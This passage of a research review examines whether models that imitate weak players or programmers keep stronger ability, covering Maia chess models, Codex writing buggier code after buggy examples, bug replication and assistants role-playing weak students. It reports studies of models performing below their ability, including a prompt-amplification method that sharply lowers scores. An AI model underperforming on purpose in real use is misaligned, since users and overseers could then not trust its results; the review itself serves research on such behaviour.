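Jiao and colleagues made a similar change to Maia-2. They froze everything except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's weights, and trained that layer to choose the best move at all 11 ratings. They trained a separate output layer for each concept and tested it on positions it had not seen. The activations before the output layer did not change, because the weights that produce them were frozen.

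The table shows how often the model chose the best move in the test positions, averaged over 71 concepts. It includes the results of steering, which the next part explains. The last row shows how often the model's moves were blunders, counting only ratings at which the original model still gets the position wrong.

| Rating setting | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
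|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunder rate | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

Below 1200, retraining raised accuracy from 14.4% to 82.8%. The 14.4% comes entirely from the setting for 1100 to 1199, because the selection ensures that the original model is always wrong at the setting below that. The selection also ensures that the original model is always right at 2000 and above, which the table omits. Retraining can't improve accuracy there and probably lowers it, since the retrained layers reach only 91.2% just below 2000.

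The improvement at low ratings is large, even though a linear layer can only weigh information already in the activations and can't calculate variations. Jiao and colleagues therefore conclude that the low-rating activations contained enough information to identify the stronger move.

Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still scored 80.0% at ratings below 1200. This rules out the possibility that the layers had merely learned to correct the particular distortions that a low rating introduces. In the training examples, the original layer already ranked the best move first, so training could only widen that move's lead over the alternatives. The wider lead remained when the rating dropped.

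But the training did supply the right answers, and the selection of positions made those answers easier to learn. According to the paper's appendix, a position qualified for a concept only if the concept was present, the best move acted on it, and the move at the lowest rating did not. For the concept of a threatened piece on e4, the right decision in every training and test example was therefore to move or defend that piece.

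A layer could therefore do well by favouring moves that deal with e4 regardless of the position, like the layer in the example that always defends. Several moves may defend the same piece, so it would still have to find the exact best move, but the original scores would help it choose among them. The share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%, which would be expected whether the layers had become better at detecting the threat or had learned to act on it every time.

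Jiao and colleagues also tested each layer on the other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, these mismatched layers did worse on average than the original model, so retraining had not produced a stronger player in general. They interpret this as evidence that each layer had learned to use knowledge of its own concept. But a general preference for moves that deal with e4 would also hurt play in positions where the best move is elsewhere, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

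A simple experiment could test whether the original result is evidence of retained knowledge. The output layer adds a constant to each move's score, regardless of the position. A researcher could retrain only these constants and leave the weights on the activations unchanged. If accuracy below 1200 rose to nearly 80%, the original result would be little evidence of retained knowledge. If it rose only slightly, the layers must be using information from the activations. It would also help to include positions in which the concept is present but irrelevant to the best move, such as one where the player should abandon a threatened pawn to give checkmate.

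### Amplifying concept features

The second intervention changes Maia-2's internal activations and leaves its output layer as it was. Jiao and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, here containing 16,384 features. They looked for the features that best distinguished positions with a given concept from positions without it. They then multiplied 1 to 20 of those features by a factor of 2 to 20 and ran the rest of Maia-2 on the changed activations.

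Below 1200, this raised accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features, with their number and the amplification factor tuned in the same way, raised it to only 16.3%. This control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would improve the model. Karvonen's experiment with the Chess-GPT skill vector had no such control.

Steering recovers less than retraining does, but it is better evidence in one respect, because it changed no weights and used the answers only to choose how many features to amplify and by how much. When steering strengthened the signal for the concept, Maia-2's own output layer chose moves that act on it. This shows that the features the autoencoder found are connected to the choice of move, which probes alone could not show.

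After steering, the moves were much better, but the probes from the first experiment detected the concepts only 0.86 percentage points more accurately on average. This also fits the second hypothesis.

The steering test used the same filtered positions, though, so responding more strongly to the concept always favoured the correct move. A beginner who reacted more strongly to every threat would also do better on a test where responding to the threat is always correct. Showing that steering restores better judgement would require testing it on positions where the threat is harmless or a distraction.

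### The computation changes too

Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful change to the output layer doesn't show where the rating normally has its effect. In Maia-2, the rating enters only in the attention blocks, so its effect must begin there.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for the location directly, using a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers, each with 16 *attention heads*, which are units that carry out attention separately. Litman removed the heads one at a time, recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed, and repeated this for ratings from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. If removing the heads of layer l changes the score by a total of m_l, the average depth of the computation is

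Σ_l l · m_l / Σ_l m_l.

The chosen moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. For the main comparison, Litman used only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating, so the move didn't change with rating. The average depth still increased with every step in rating. From a rating of 700 to 2500, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

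The average depth also increased with rating for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the model gave those blunders less probability at higher ratings. This suggests that the increase isn't simply a result of the model becoming more confident in good moves.

For knight forks, much of the change came from two attention heads in later layers. Their effect grew four to eight times as the rating rose, and made up 30% of the total at a rating of 2500. One of them appears to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. A head in an early layer, which responds to valuable pieces near each other, had roughly the same effect at all ratings.

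In Litman's experiment, Maia-3 computes the same move differently at different ratings. At low ratings, later and more specialized parts of the model contribute less. Playing Dumb found that the facts that can be read from inside a model stay the same even when its move changes. The two results are compatible, but Litman's makes it harder to think of a model at a weak setting as doing a strong player's full calculation and then choosing a different move at the end.

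The heads might contribute less because they compute less, which would be closer to the first hypothesis. Or the layers after them might respond less to the same output, which would be closer to the second. Removing a head cannot distinguish these explanations, but probing what the knight head computes at several ratings could.

The rating ranges also differ. For three of the four pieces, more than half of the change in depth happens between 700 and 1100, and for bishops just under half does. Maia-2 puts all players below 1100 into one category, so Jiao and colleagues could not have seen changes within that range. The models differ in design too, because Maia-3 attaches the rating to every square from the start, which gives the rating more opportunity to affect how the network represents the board. Running the 172 probes on Maia-3 at ratings down to 700 would be a harder test of the claim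 that representation stays constant.

### A model that saw only weak players' games

The most informative control would repeat the retraining on a network that was never trained on strong players' games. Maia-2's training included games by players rated 2000 and above, and it is still unknown whether its activations at a low rating setting contain more information than those of a model trained only on beginners' games.

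Such models are feasible. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models only on games by players up to a maximum rating, and the first-generation Maia for level 1100 learned from players near that level. A closer match to Maia-2 would share its design but learn only from weak players. Tang and colleagues' balanced training set contains about 4.7 million games in which both players were rated below 1100. That is less than 3% of the games Maia-2 learned from, so the comparison would also need a model trained on an equally small sample of games from all ratings.

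A researcher would then retrain the output layers of both models on the same positions and answers. If the model trained on beginners' games also reached about 80%, the retraining would mainly show that basic facts about the board, together with the right answers, are enough to find these moves. Maia-2 at a low rating might then contain no more than the beginners' model does. If the beginners' model stayed far below 80% while the one trained on all ratings came close, the difference would have to come from strong players' games. That would be direct evidence that Maia-2's activations retain what it learned from strong players even while it predicts a beginner's blunder.

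## Do code models write worse code when the surrounding code looks careless?

Programs don't come with a rating of their author's skill, so a model that adjusts to that skill has to estimate it from the code it is continuing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether careless code in a prompt makes such a model write worse code. They used Codex, a family of GPT models they had trained further on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. Like the chess models, Codex learned only to predict what came next, and GitHub hosts plenty of bad code as well as good.

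### The Codex experiment

To measure Codex's ability, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each gives a function's name and a *docstring*, a plain-English description of what the function should do. The model writes the function, and a program runs tests on it. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

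The experiment used 158 of these problems, and the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for 30 of them. Depending on the condition, a prompt began with three correctly solved problems, three problems with buggy solutions, or no examples. The examples were drawn at random from the 30, excluding the problem that Codex had to solve. Some prompts also had a comment just before the new problem that said "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The researchers used a low temperature of 0.2.

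One of the buggy solutions is supposed to list the planets that lie between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune, but returns nothing when the first planet is farther from the Sun than the second, even though the docstring includes an example of this case. A hurried programmer could easily make this mistake without noticing.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

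The problem and the weights were the same in each condition, so the difference must come from the context. Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex could write less buggy code than it did after the buggy examples. They call this misalignment, meaning roughly that a model can do what its user wants but does something else.

The result without examples fits the mixture formula, since a bare docstring could come from any programmer on GitHub. Correct examples suggest a careful author, but they also show that a complete, working function follows each docstring, which is not always true on GitHub. Chen and colleagues print some random samples that the 12-billion-parameter model wrote without examples, at a higher temperature. One of its eight attempts at a function that recognizes prime numbers contains only a note to implement it later and a command that does nothing. That is a reasonable prediction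 of an unfinished file, whatever its author's skill. Comparing buggy examples with correct ones avoids most of this problem, because both show a complete function after each docstring.

### Why the gap grew with model size

Larger Codex models performed better than smaller ones even after buggy examples, although the gap between performance after buggy and bug-free examples widened with size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a study of tasks on which larger language models do worse, points this out.

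Both trends follow if larger models are better at programming and at recognizing what kind of programmer they are predicting. Suppose a small model writes a correct function 10% of the time when it predicts a careful programmer and 8% of the time when it predicts a careless one. The examples change its estimate of the author only slightly, with the probability of a careful author at 60% after correct examples and 40% after buggy ones. It therefore succeeds 9.2% of the time after correct examples and 8.8% of the time after buggy ones.

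A larger model might succeed 50% of the time when writing as a careful programmer and 25% when writing as a careless one. It might also assign a 90% probability to the author being careful after correct examples and 20% after buggy ones. It would then succeed 47.5% of the time after correct examples and 30% after buggy ones. It does far better than the small model after buggy examples, but the gap between its two success rates is 17.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the small model.

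The gap between scores with clean and buggy examples could widen with model size even if larger models were no better at inferring anything about the author. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of its successes, for whatever reason, a model that solves 8% of problems would lose 2 percentage points and one that solves 40% would lose 10. Evidence that larger models are more sensitive to the examples would have to show that they lose a larger fraction of their successes.

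McKenzie and colleagues call the general tendency to reproduce mistakes from the training text *unwanted imitation*. Larger models are generally better at predicting patterns, so they should also be better at predicting undesirable ones.

Their own evidence for this mechanism is limited. They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and they attribute only one of the 11 winning tasks to unwanted imitation. That task tests *modus tollens*, a kind of inference that people often get wrong. For example, if John has a pet, then he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. Most small models correctly accepted the conclusion nearly every time, while most large ones nearly always rejected it. But the right answer was "Yes" in every example, so a general shift towards answering "No" would have produced the same result.

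GPT-4 then answered almost all of these questions correctly, and the two largest models in the PaLM series also improved. Chen and colleagues expected the misalignment they found in Codex to persist, and probably to worsen, with more data, parameters and training. That forecast is worth checking on newer models, because the trend on the logic task held across many model sizes before it reversed.

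### Careless authors, copied patterns and bad starts

Bad code in a prompt can lower the quality of a completion in several ways. The model may infer that the author is careless and predict the mistakes such a person would make. It may copy a local pattern, for example by leaving out a check because the function above leaves it out. Or it may have to continue code that is already wrong, which even a careful programmer would struggle to finish correctly.

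The Codex experiment rules out having to build on buggy code as an explanation for worse output. Each buggy example is a complete function, and Codex then writes a new one that doesn't depend on it, so it could give the same answer it would have given after correct examples.

Copying is harder to rule out. The examples come from different problems, so Codex couldn't reproduce a whole faulty solution, but it could pick up a habit such as ending a loop one step too early. A model that copies should repeat the kinds of bugs in its prompt, while a model that has inferred a careless author should also make other kinds of mistakes. An overall success rate does not distinguish between these two explanations.

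Chen and colleagues consider another objection, that buggy examples might confuse the model. If such prompts are very different from the training data, Codex might be unable to write good code after them, and the result would then show a lack of robustness. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains so much poor code. They also designed the bugs to be common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that compiles and often runs without errors.

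This is a good reply for each bug by itself but less convincing for the whole prompt. Three wrong functions in a row, each below a precise docstring with worked examples, may be much rarer on GitHub than any one of the bugs. The bugs aren't all subtle either. One function in the researchers' sample prompt ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`, which is a syntax error in Python because the expression has no `else`.

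Codex's success rate after correct examples also doesn't establish that it can write equally good code after buggy ones. Karvonen had the same problem with random chess openings, and addressed it by adding a skill vector that raised the network's score in those games. A similar gain after buggy prompts would show that Codex could still write good code in that context.

### When the code is already wrong

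A flawed beginning to a function can harm a model's completion far more than the rest of the context. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced one operator in each with its opposite, such as plus with minus, and cut the solution off at a later line. Models then had to finish the function in each of the 1,896 resulting test cases, which are called buggy-HumanEval. For comparison, the researchers also cut the unaltered solutions at the same lines.

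The table shows how often a single completion passed all the tests, for two sizes each of two models, CodeGen and InCoder.

| Model | Correct start | Start with one bug | No start | Start with one bug, program repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 22.7% |
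| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 25.2% |

A single wrong operator cut success rates from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Without further information, this could look like an extreme case of a model predicting what a careless programmer would write.

In one of the problems, the function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct solution starts with a balance of zero and adds each deposit or withdrawal, but the altered one subtracts them. A programmer who continues in the natural way will check whether the balance is below zero. Because the sign is reversed, the function will then report an overdraft after two deposits. Checking whether the balance is *above* zero would give the right answer, but very few people would write that. CodeGen did change its completion in response to the altered operator, but the program still failed.

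Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that a buggy start can make a correct solution difficult or impossible to reach without changing the existing code. Even a model that always predicted what an expert would write might therefore fail most of these tests, so the low scores are weak evidence that a model has inferred a careless author.

The large fall also reflects the loss of a correct start, which gives away part of the answer. When Dinh and colleagues removed the partial code, leaving only the problem statement and the first line of the function, the success rate was only 3.9% to 9.3%. Losing the correct start therefore explains most of the fall from about 50%. Having a buggy start instead of none lowered the success rate by about 3 to 6 more percentage points.

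The last column of the table is further evidence that many of the completions were sensible. Dinh and colleagues let the models finish the buggy code, then ran a separate repair program that can correct operators, variable names and constants. Between 22.5% and 25.2% of the programs then passed. In many of these cases, the repair program probably just restored the altered operator, and the model's own lines were good enough. The repair program may also have corrected some of the model's mistakes, so these figures do not give the exact share of sound completions.

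They found a similar pattern in code from programming contests, where the bugs were real. They paired a contestant's rejected solution with the same person's later accepted one and gave the models the first half of each to complete. The models' success rates were 24.1% to 37.8% when they started from accepted solutions and 1.2% to 4.3% when they started from rejected ones.

### Bugs that the model has seen before

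A model may also reproduce a mistake because its training data contained the same line, even when nothing in the prompt looks careless. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from open-source Java projects. Each model was given the code that came before a faulty line and asked to continue it. On average, a model's next line counted as correct in about 151 cases and as buggy in about 149. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the programmer's original mistake, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%.

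The prompt was the same whether the next line was the bug or its fix, so the code in it may not have looked careless. But it ended where a programmer had made a mistake, and such places are probably harder than average. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary ones. A model that reproduces the old bug exactly may have memorized it, or the mistake may be one that both people and models tend to make.

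Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tried to separate memorization from other causes by checking the models' training data. They took 16,899 pairs of one-line Java bugs and fixes and searched for both versions in the Stack-v2, a public code collection that supplied training data for the models they tested. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the bug for 7% and only the fix for 14%.

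They then gave the models the lines before each bug and sampled five continuations at temperature 0.8. In all four groups, the models produced the exact buggy line much more often than the exact fix. The tendency was strongest when only the bug had appeared in the training data. When only the fix had appeared, the models produced it only slightly more often, if at all.

The probabilities that the models gave to the two versions were more balanced. One way to compare them is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities of a line's tokens, which corresponds to average log loss. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called StarCoder2 preferred the fix in 62% of pairs when it had seen only the fix, 57% when it had seen neither version, and 44% when it had seen only the bug. For another model, SmolLM3, the figures were 54%, 56% and 44%. (The results for a third model,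 Mellum-4B, are harder to use. Its geometric means and its perplexities point in different directions, although one is the reciprocal of the other and they should always agree.)

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the least probable token in each version. The fix scored better on this measure in 68% to 79% of pairs, whichever version the model had seen. They suggest that the models have in some sense learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

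If so, the model would clearly be writing worse code than it can, but the evidence does not show this. The probability of sampling a line is the product of all its token probabilities, and the smallest one can be a poor guide to that product. The measure also favoured the fix more strongly when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix, which would be strange if the measure reflected what the model had learned about correctness.

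Both results could hold for a simpler reason. Most lines are improbable in either version, so they count towards the preference figures but almost never appear in five samples. The exact matches come from the minority of lines that are easy to predict, and in those the common mistake may be much more probable than the fix.

The effect of seeing only the bug may not be entirely due to memory either. Those bugs survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) before someone fixed them, compared with 6,169 for the whole set. Bugs that last so long may look especially natural, so a model might produce them without having read them. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a review of 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code, identifies a need for more controlled research on attributing such errors to their causes.

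### Tests on current models

Insecure code in the context still makes newer models write less secure code. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from publicly recorded security flaws in 51 open-source projects. They removed the flawed code and asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, to write it again from a description of what it should do, which mentioned no attack or defence. Each result had to pass ordinary tests and withstand a real exploit.

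In 74 of the tasks, the project already contained another piece of code with the same weakness. The baseline prompt for these tasks included the project's relevant safeguards. Adding one such insecure example at a random position raised the share of code that worked but could be exploited by 6.3 percentage points across three models. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by 0.6 points, and 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised it by no more than 0.9.

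The comparison with irrelevant code makes it unlikely that a longer or more cluttered prompt had simply distracted the models. The Codex experiment had no control of this kind. A bad start is not the explanation either. The models wrote the missing part from the beginning, and for 143 of the 145 tasks an independent reviewer had shown that a new, secure solution was possible without changing anything else. (For the other two, the original fix worked.)

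Bad surrounding code still affects current models, at least for security, but this test does not show that they infer a careless author. The inserted code handled the same kind of untrusted input without the necessary check, so a model that used it as a template would reproduce the flaw. Across all the ways Yu and colleagues built prompts, 19% of the working but exploitable programs closely resembled an insecure example in the context, according to an automatic label that was right about 72% of the time. A test of whether the author's apparent skill has an effect would need to insert careless code with a different weakness, which the model could not copy into its answer.

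One of their cases shows how much copying can help. An image-reading library failed to check for zero-width images in its code for GIF files, though it did so in its code for other formats. With four kinds of prompt that left out the check, GPT-5.4 wrote a GIF reader that worked but crashed on a zero-width image in every run. When the prompt included the library's reader for the Targa format, GPT-5.4 copied that reader's check, and its code was secure every time. GPT-5.4 could clearly write the check, so the code that crashed understated its ability, but nothing in this case suggests that it had inferred that the programmer was weak. It may have followed the description in the prompt and overlooked a danger that the description did not mention.

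Yu and colleagues also studied coding agents, which search a project before writing code. When a project contained an insecure example, the agents came across it in 43% to 51% of runs. They wrote working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs where they saw the example and 48.4% of runs where they didn't. The agents chose what to read, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but the gap is in the direction expected from the controlled test.

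### Asking for better code

If a predictor responds to signs of quality, a developer can supply those signs deliberately. Chen and colleagues suggest labelling training code by quality, then always giving the model the high-quality label when people use it. This would work like the rating input of a chess model. The model could learn from bad code without having to infer whether to produce more of it.

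DeepMind did something similar in 2022 with AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Contest websites record whether each submission passed, so DeepMind could train the model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect and then ask only for correct ones. The label is informative because it matched the code's correctness throughout training.

StarCoder, an open code model released in 2023, scored higher on HumanEval when the prompt began with a comment labeling the code as a correct implementation of the exercise. This may be because the comment implies a more skilled author, or because it suggests a file of finished solutions, where an empty function or a reminder to write the code later is less likely.

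An author's name in the prompt can also serve as a cue. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) studied the security of code from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that ran on a version of Codex, and included author names among the prompt details it varied. About 40% of the code Copilot generated in this study contained vulnerabilities, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). Names are hard to interpret as evidence about skill because a well-known developer's name is also associated with particular libraries and a particular style, which could themselves make code safer or less safe.

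Plain instructions have had small effects in the controlled tests. For a base model, an instruction in a comment is just more text in the file. Few programmers on GitHub write comments telling someone to ignore the bugs above, and the buggy functions are much more direct evidence of what will follow. This may be why the instruction helped Codex so little.

Yu and colleagues tested whether current models, which are trained to follow instructions, write more secure code when asked. They added a general reminder about security to prompts that otherwise contained only the file to complete. The share of code that both worked and resisted the exploit rose from 12.6% to 13.9%, less than the 3-point change they had set in advance as the smallest that would matter in practice. The share that passed the ordinary tests fell by 1.8 points, partly because some of the new code rejected harmless input.

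## Can assistants convincingly perform worse than they are able to?

Most people use post-trained models, whose further training rewards helpful and correct answers. Unlike a base model's training, this usually doesn't reward an assistant for reproducing an author's mistakes.

Some sensitivity to skill may survive this training. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested three models on factual questions while varying what the models knew about the user. The models gave worse responses to users with weaker English or less education. People who write poorly online may get poorer replies, and the models may still be predicting that pattern. But the study also counted refusals, which may come from safety training rather than sensitivity to skill. A more direct test is to tell an assistant to perform like someone weaker.

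### Playing a weak student

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told five post-trained models to solve grade-school maths problems as a student of high or low proficiency. They described the student in the *system prompt*, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. They also tried a method that amplifies the prompt's effect. The table shows the share of problems each model solved.

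| Model | Strong student | Weak student | Strong student, amplified | Weak student, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 91.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 92.5% | 91.0% | 75.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 95.0% | 94.5% | 83.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 83.5% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 12.5% |
| Olmo-3.1, 32 billion | 89.0% | 19.0% | 81.5% | 10.5% |

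Without amplification, the Qwen models did almost as well when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. Llama and Olmo did much worse as weak students, so training a model to be an assistant doesn't always stop it from lowering its performance.

To amplify the prompt, Dong and colleagues run the model twice for each token, once with the student's prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a score z, and the sampler then uses

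z_student + α(z_student − z_default),

where α sets the strength. The amplified columns in the table use α = 2.

Suppose a model is choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If the right answer's score is higher by d, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). With the default prompt, d might be 6, so the right answer has a probability of 99.8%. With the student's prompt, d might be 2, for a probability of 88%. At temperature 0, the model gives the right answer every time with either prompt, but with α = 1, d becomes 2 + (2 − 6) = −2, so it gives the wrong answer every time.

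Dong and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0, so the Qwen models' high scores don't show that the weak student's prompt had no effect. The prompt may have made mistakes more likely without making them the most likely output. Repeating the test at temperature 1 would show whether it did.

Amplification does some general damage, since it also lowered the scores for strong students. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score dropped 17 points for strong students and 80 points for weak ones, so most of the larger drop came from the description of the student. Amplification also gives only coarse control over the score, since that model's score as a weak student fell from 91% to 31.5% at α = 1 and to 11% at α = 2.

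No one can say which of these scores is right for a "low-proficiency" student. *PS2* (2026) argues that prompts can't reliably produce a target level of skill without a mapping between test scores and descriptions of students. Maia-2 has such a mapping because it learned from the moves of players at each rating.

Milička and colleagues reported in the journal PLOS ONE in 2024 that models could lower their performance when playing children of different ages. Newer results from Dong and colleagues are less favorable. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. When they asked models to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, the text for the youngest writers was three or more school grades too advanced. Amplifying the prompt reduced the average error by up to about half. Simple writing is a limited test of the role, though,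 because a model could use a child's vocabulary and still give the melting point of iron.

### The right number of mistakes and the right mistakes

An assistant can match a weaker pupil's score without imitating the pupil convincingly. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column would answer 52 − 38 = 26 and 71 − 46 = 35, which are wrong, and 58 − 32 = 26, which is right because it needs no borrowing. An assistant playing this pupil might answer 15, 25 and 24. It also gets one problem out of three right, but it is the second instead of the third, and the pupil would not make either of the assistant's mistakes.

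*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a valid simulated student must do. It should apply a misconception consistently wherever relevant, so a student who answers 26 to the first problem should answer 35 to the second. Its mistakes and explanations should follow from what the student does and doesn't know, and stay the same when someone rewords a problem or continues the conversation. On everything else, it should perform at the student's level, and should not use knowledge the student lacks or guess at random.

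Yuan and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment, that assistants find this hard because they cannot "unknow" what they have learned. They say a model's expert knowledge shapes its reasoning even when it plays a novice. Jiao and colleagues similarly warn that simulated novices may keep an expert's reasoning. They cite two works for this, one of which is *LLMs Are Too Smart to Be Average*, a 2026 paper by Guo, Shi and Li about controlling proficiency while a model generates text. However, retaining knowledge does not necessarily prevent a model from imitating someone weaker. Maia-2 can make weak players' moves without forgetting how to make strong ones, but it had millions of weak players' moves to learn from.

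Yuan and colleagues also want developers to state how they specify a simulated student's knowledge. Their scale runs from E0, where nothing is specified, to E4, where data from real learners determine both what the student knows and how that changes. A prompt that only tells a model to act like a fifth-grader is at E0.

Such prompts can fail to produce even the right number of mistakes. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, while the basic simulators were almost always right. One prompt specified a Norwegian fifth-grader taking a reading test who might not always answer correctly. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the real pupils' spread than the simulators' was.

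*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) reports that, without guidance, strong general models outperform average students, while weaker models may match them only by coincidence. For example, a weak model could score 70% because it can't solve the other 30% of the problems, rather than because it is imitating a student.

Simulating a whole class gives better results, but on a less demanding measure. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated classes of 300 students, with 75 below the basic level, 105 at it, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. The correlation between the shares of simulated and real students who got each question right ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and school grade. The models therefore partly reproduced which questions were harder, but they may not have made the right number of mistakes, because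 a class that scored 20 percentage points too high on every question would still have a perfect correlation. The paper also suggests that models that are good at maths may be worse at simulating students who struggle with it.

The reasoning behind an answer can also reveal an imitation. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) asked models to continue the spoken reasoning of novice learners. The continuations were fluent, but they were more coherent, wordier and more directed at the solution than those of real learners, who hesitate, lose track of their reasoning and express frustration.

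### Simulating novice programmers

In programming, simulated mistakes can be compared with large records of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used code that 410 undergraduates wrote for an introductory Java course in 2019. The researchers kept 74,080 distinct submissions that compiled but gave wrong results, covering 37 problems. They then prompted five models to write solutions that would compile, contain exactly one logical error and look like a plausible student attempt.

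The researchers turned each program into a tree of its structure and counted the changes needed to turn a model's program into the most similar student submission. With the best of three prompting methods, the average was about 16 changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, 20 for GPT-4o, 57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81 for GPT-5. For most models, the match was worse on problems with more student submissions.

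These distances are hard to interpret. The measure doesn't adjust for a program's length, so a model that writes longer code may get a worse score even if its mistake is realistic. It also compares each program only with its nearest match, so a model could score well by repeating one common error. Keramati and colleagues therefore measured variety separately. The method that brought Claude Sonnet 4's programs closest to students' code reduced their variety by about a quarter.

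Two annotators also judged 205 student programs and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which. They took 164 of the model's programs, or 83.7%, for students' work. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the model's errors were functionally indistinguishable from students' errors, but they don't report how often the annotators correctly identified real student programs. If the annotators nearly always answered "student", the 83.7% would be weak evidence that the model imitates students well.

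The same annotators also found clear differences between the model's mistakes and the students'. They rated the model's as more plausible, at 4.27 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale. Most of the model's mistakes were tidy. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of them, compared with 24.9% of the students', and boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step early, made up 21.9%, compared with 12.2%. Only 7.1% of the model's programs fitted none of the named categories, compared with 28.3% of the students', often because the student programs had several faults or the whole approach was wrong.

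The prompts are partly responsible because they required exactly one error in each program. Since every program was supposed to be wrong, the study tests whether a model can imitate the kinds of mistakes students make, but not whether it makes them at the right rate.

*Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) gave models more help. The study took 30 documented misconceptions about Python and used a language model to write two questions for each. In one question, a program checks whether a list is non-empty *and* whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check. A student who believes Python always evaluates both sides of an "and" would expect an error. Thirteen models had to choose an answer as if they held the misconception.

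When playing a student with a given misconception, Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fits the misconception 96.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 95.0% of the time. Both had answered all 60 questions correctly when not playing a role. Current assistants can therefore reliably choose a specific wrong answer when told what the student believes. This task is easier than playing a novice in general, because the prompt supplied the misconception and the possible answers. It did not require knowledge of which misconceptions are common or how often real students hold them.

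Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialized for programming, followed the misconception only 45.0% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.3% of the time. A general Qwen3 model of the same size followed it 86.7% of the time. In its written reasoning, the coding model began by assuming the misconception, then abandoned it and solved the problem.

Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. Results from the older Qwen2.5 models give this explanation mixed support. The coding version with 14 billion parameters followed the misconception slightly less often than the general one (55.0% compared with 61.7%), but the coding version with 7 billion followed it more often (53.4% compared with 38.3%). Training on code may make it harder for a model to stay in the role, but these comparisons don't show that it always does.

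### Base models compared with assistants

If post-training makes imitation harder, a base model should imitate better than the assistant that its developer made from it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for opinions, using three base models, their post-trained versions, and 59 questions from a Pew Research Center survey about the economy.

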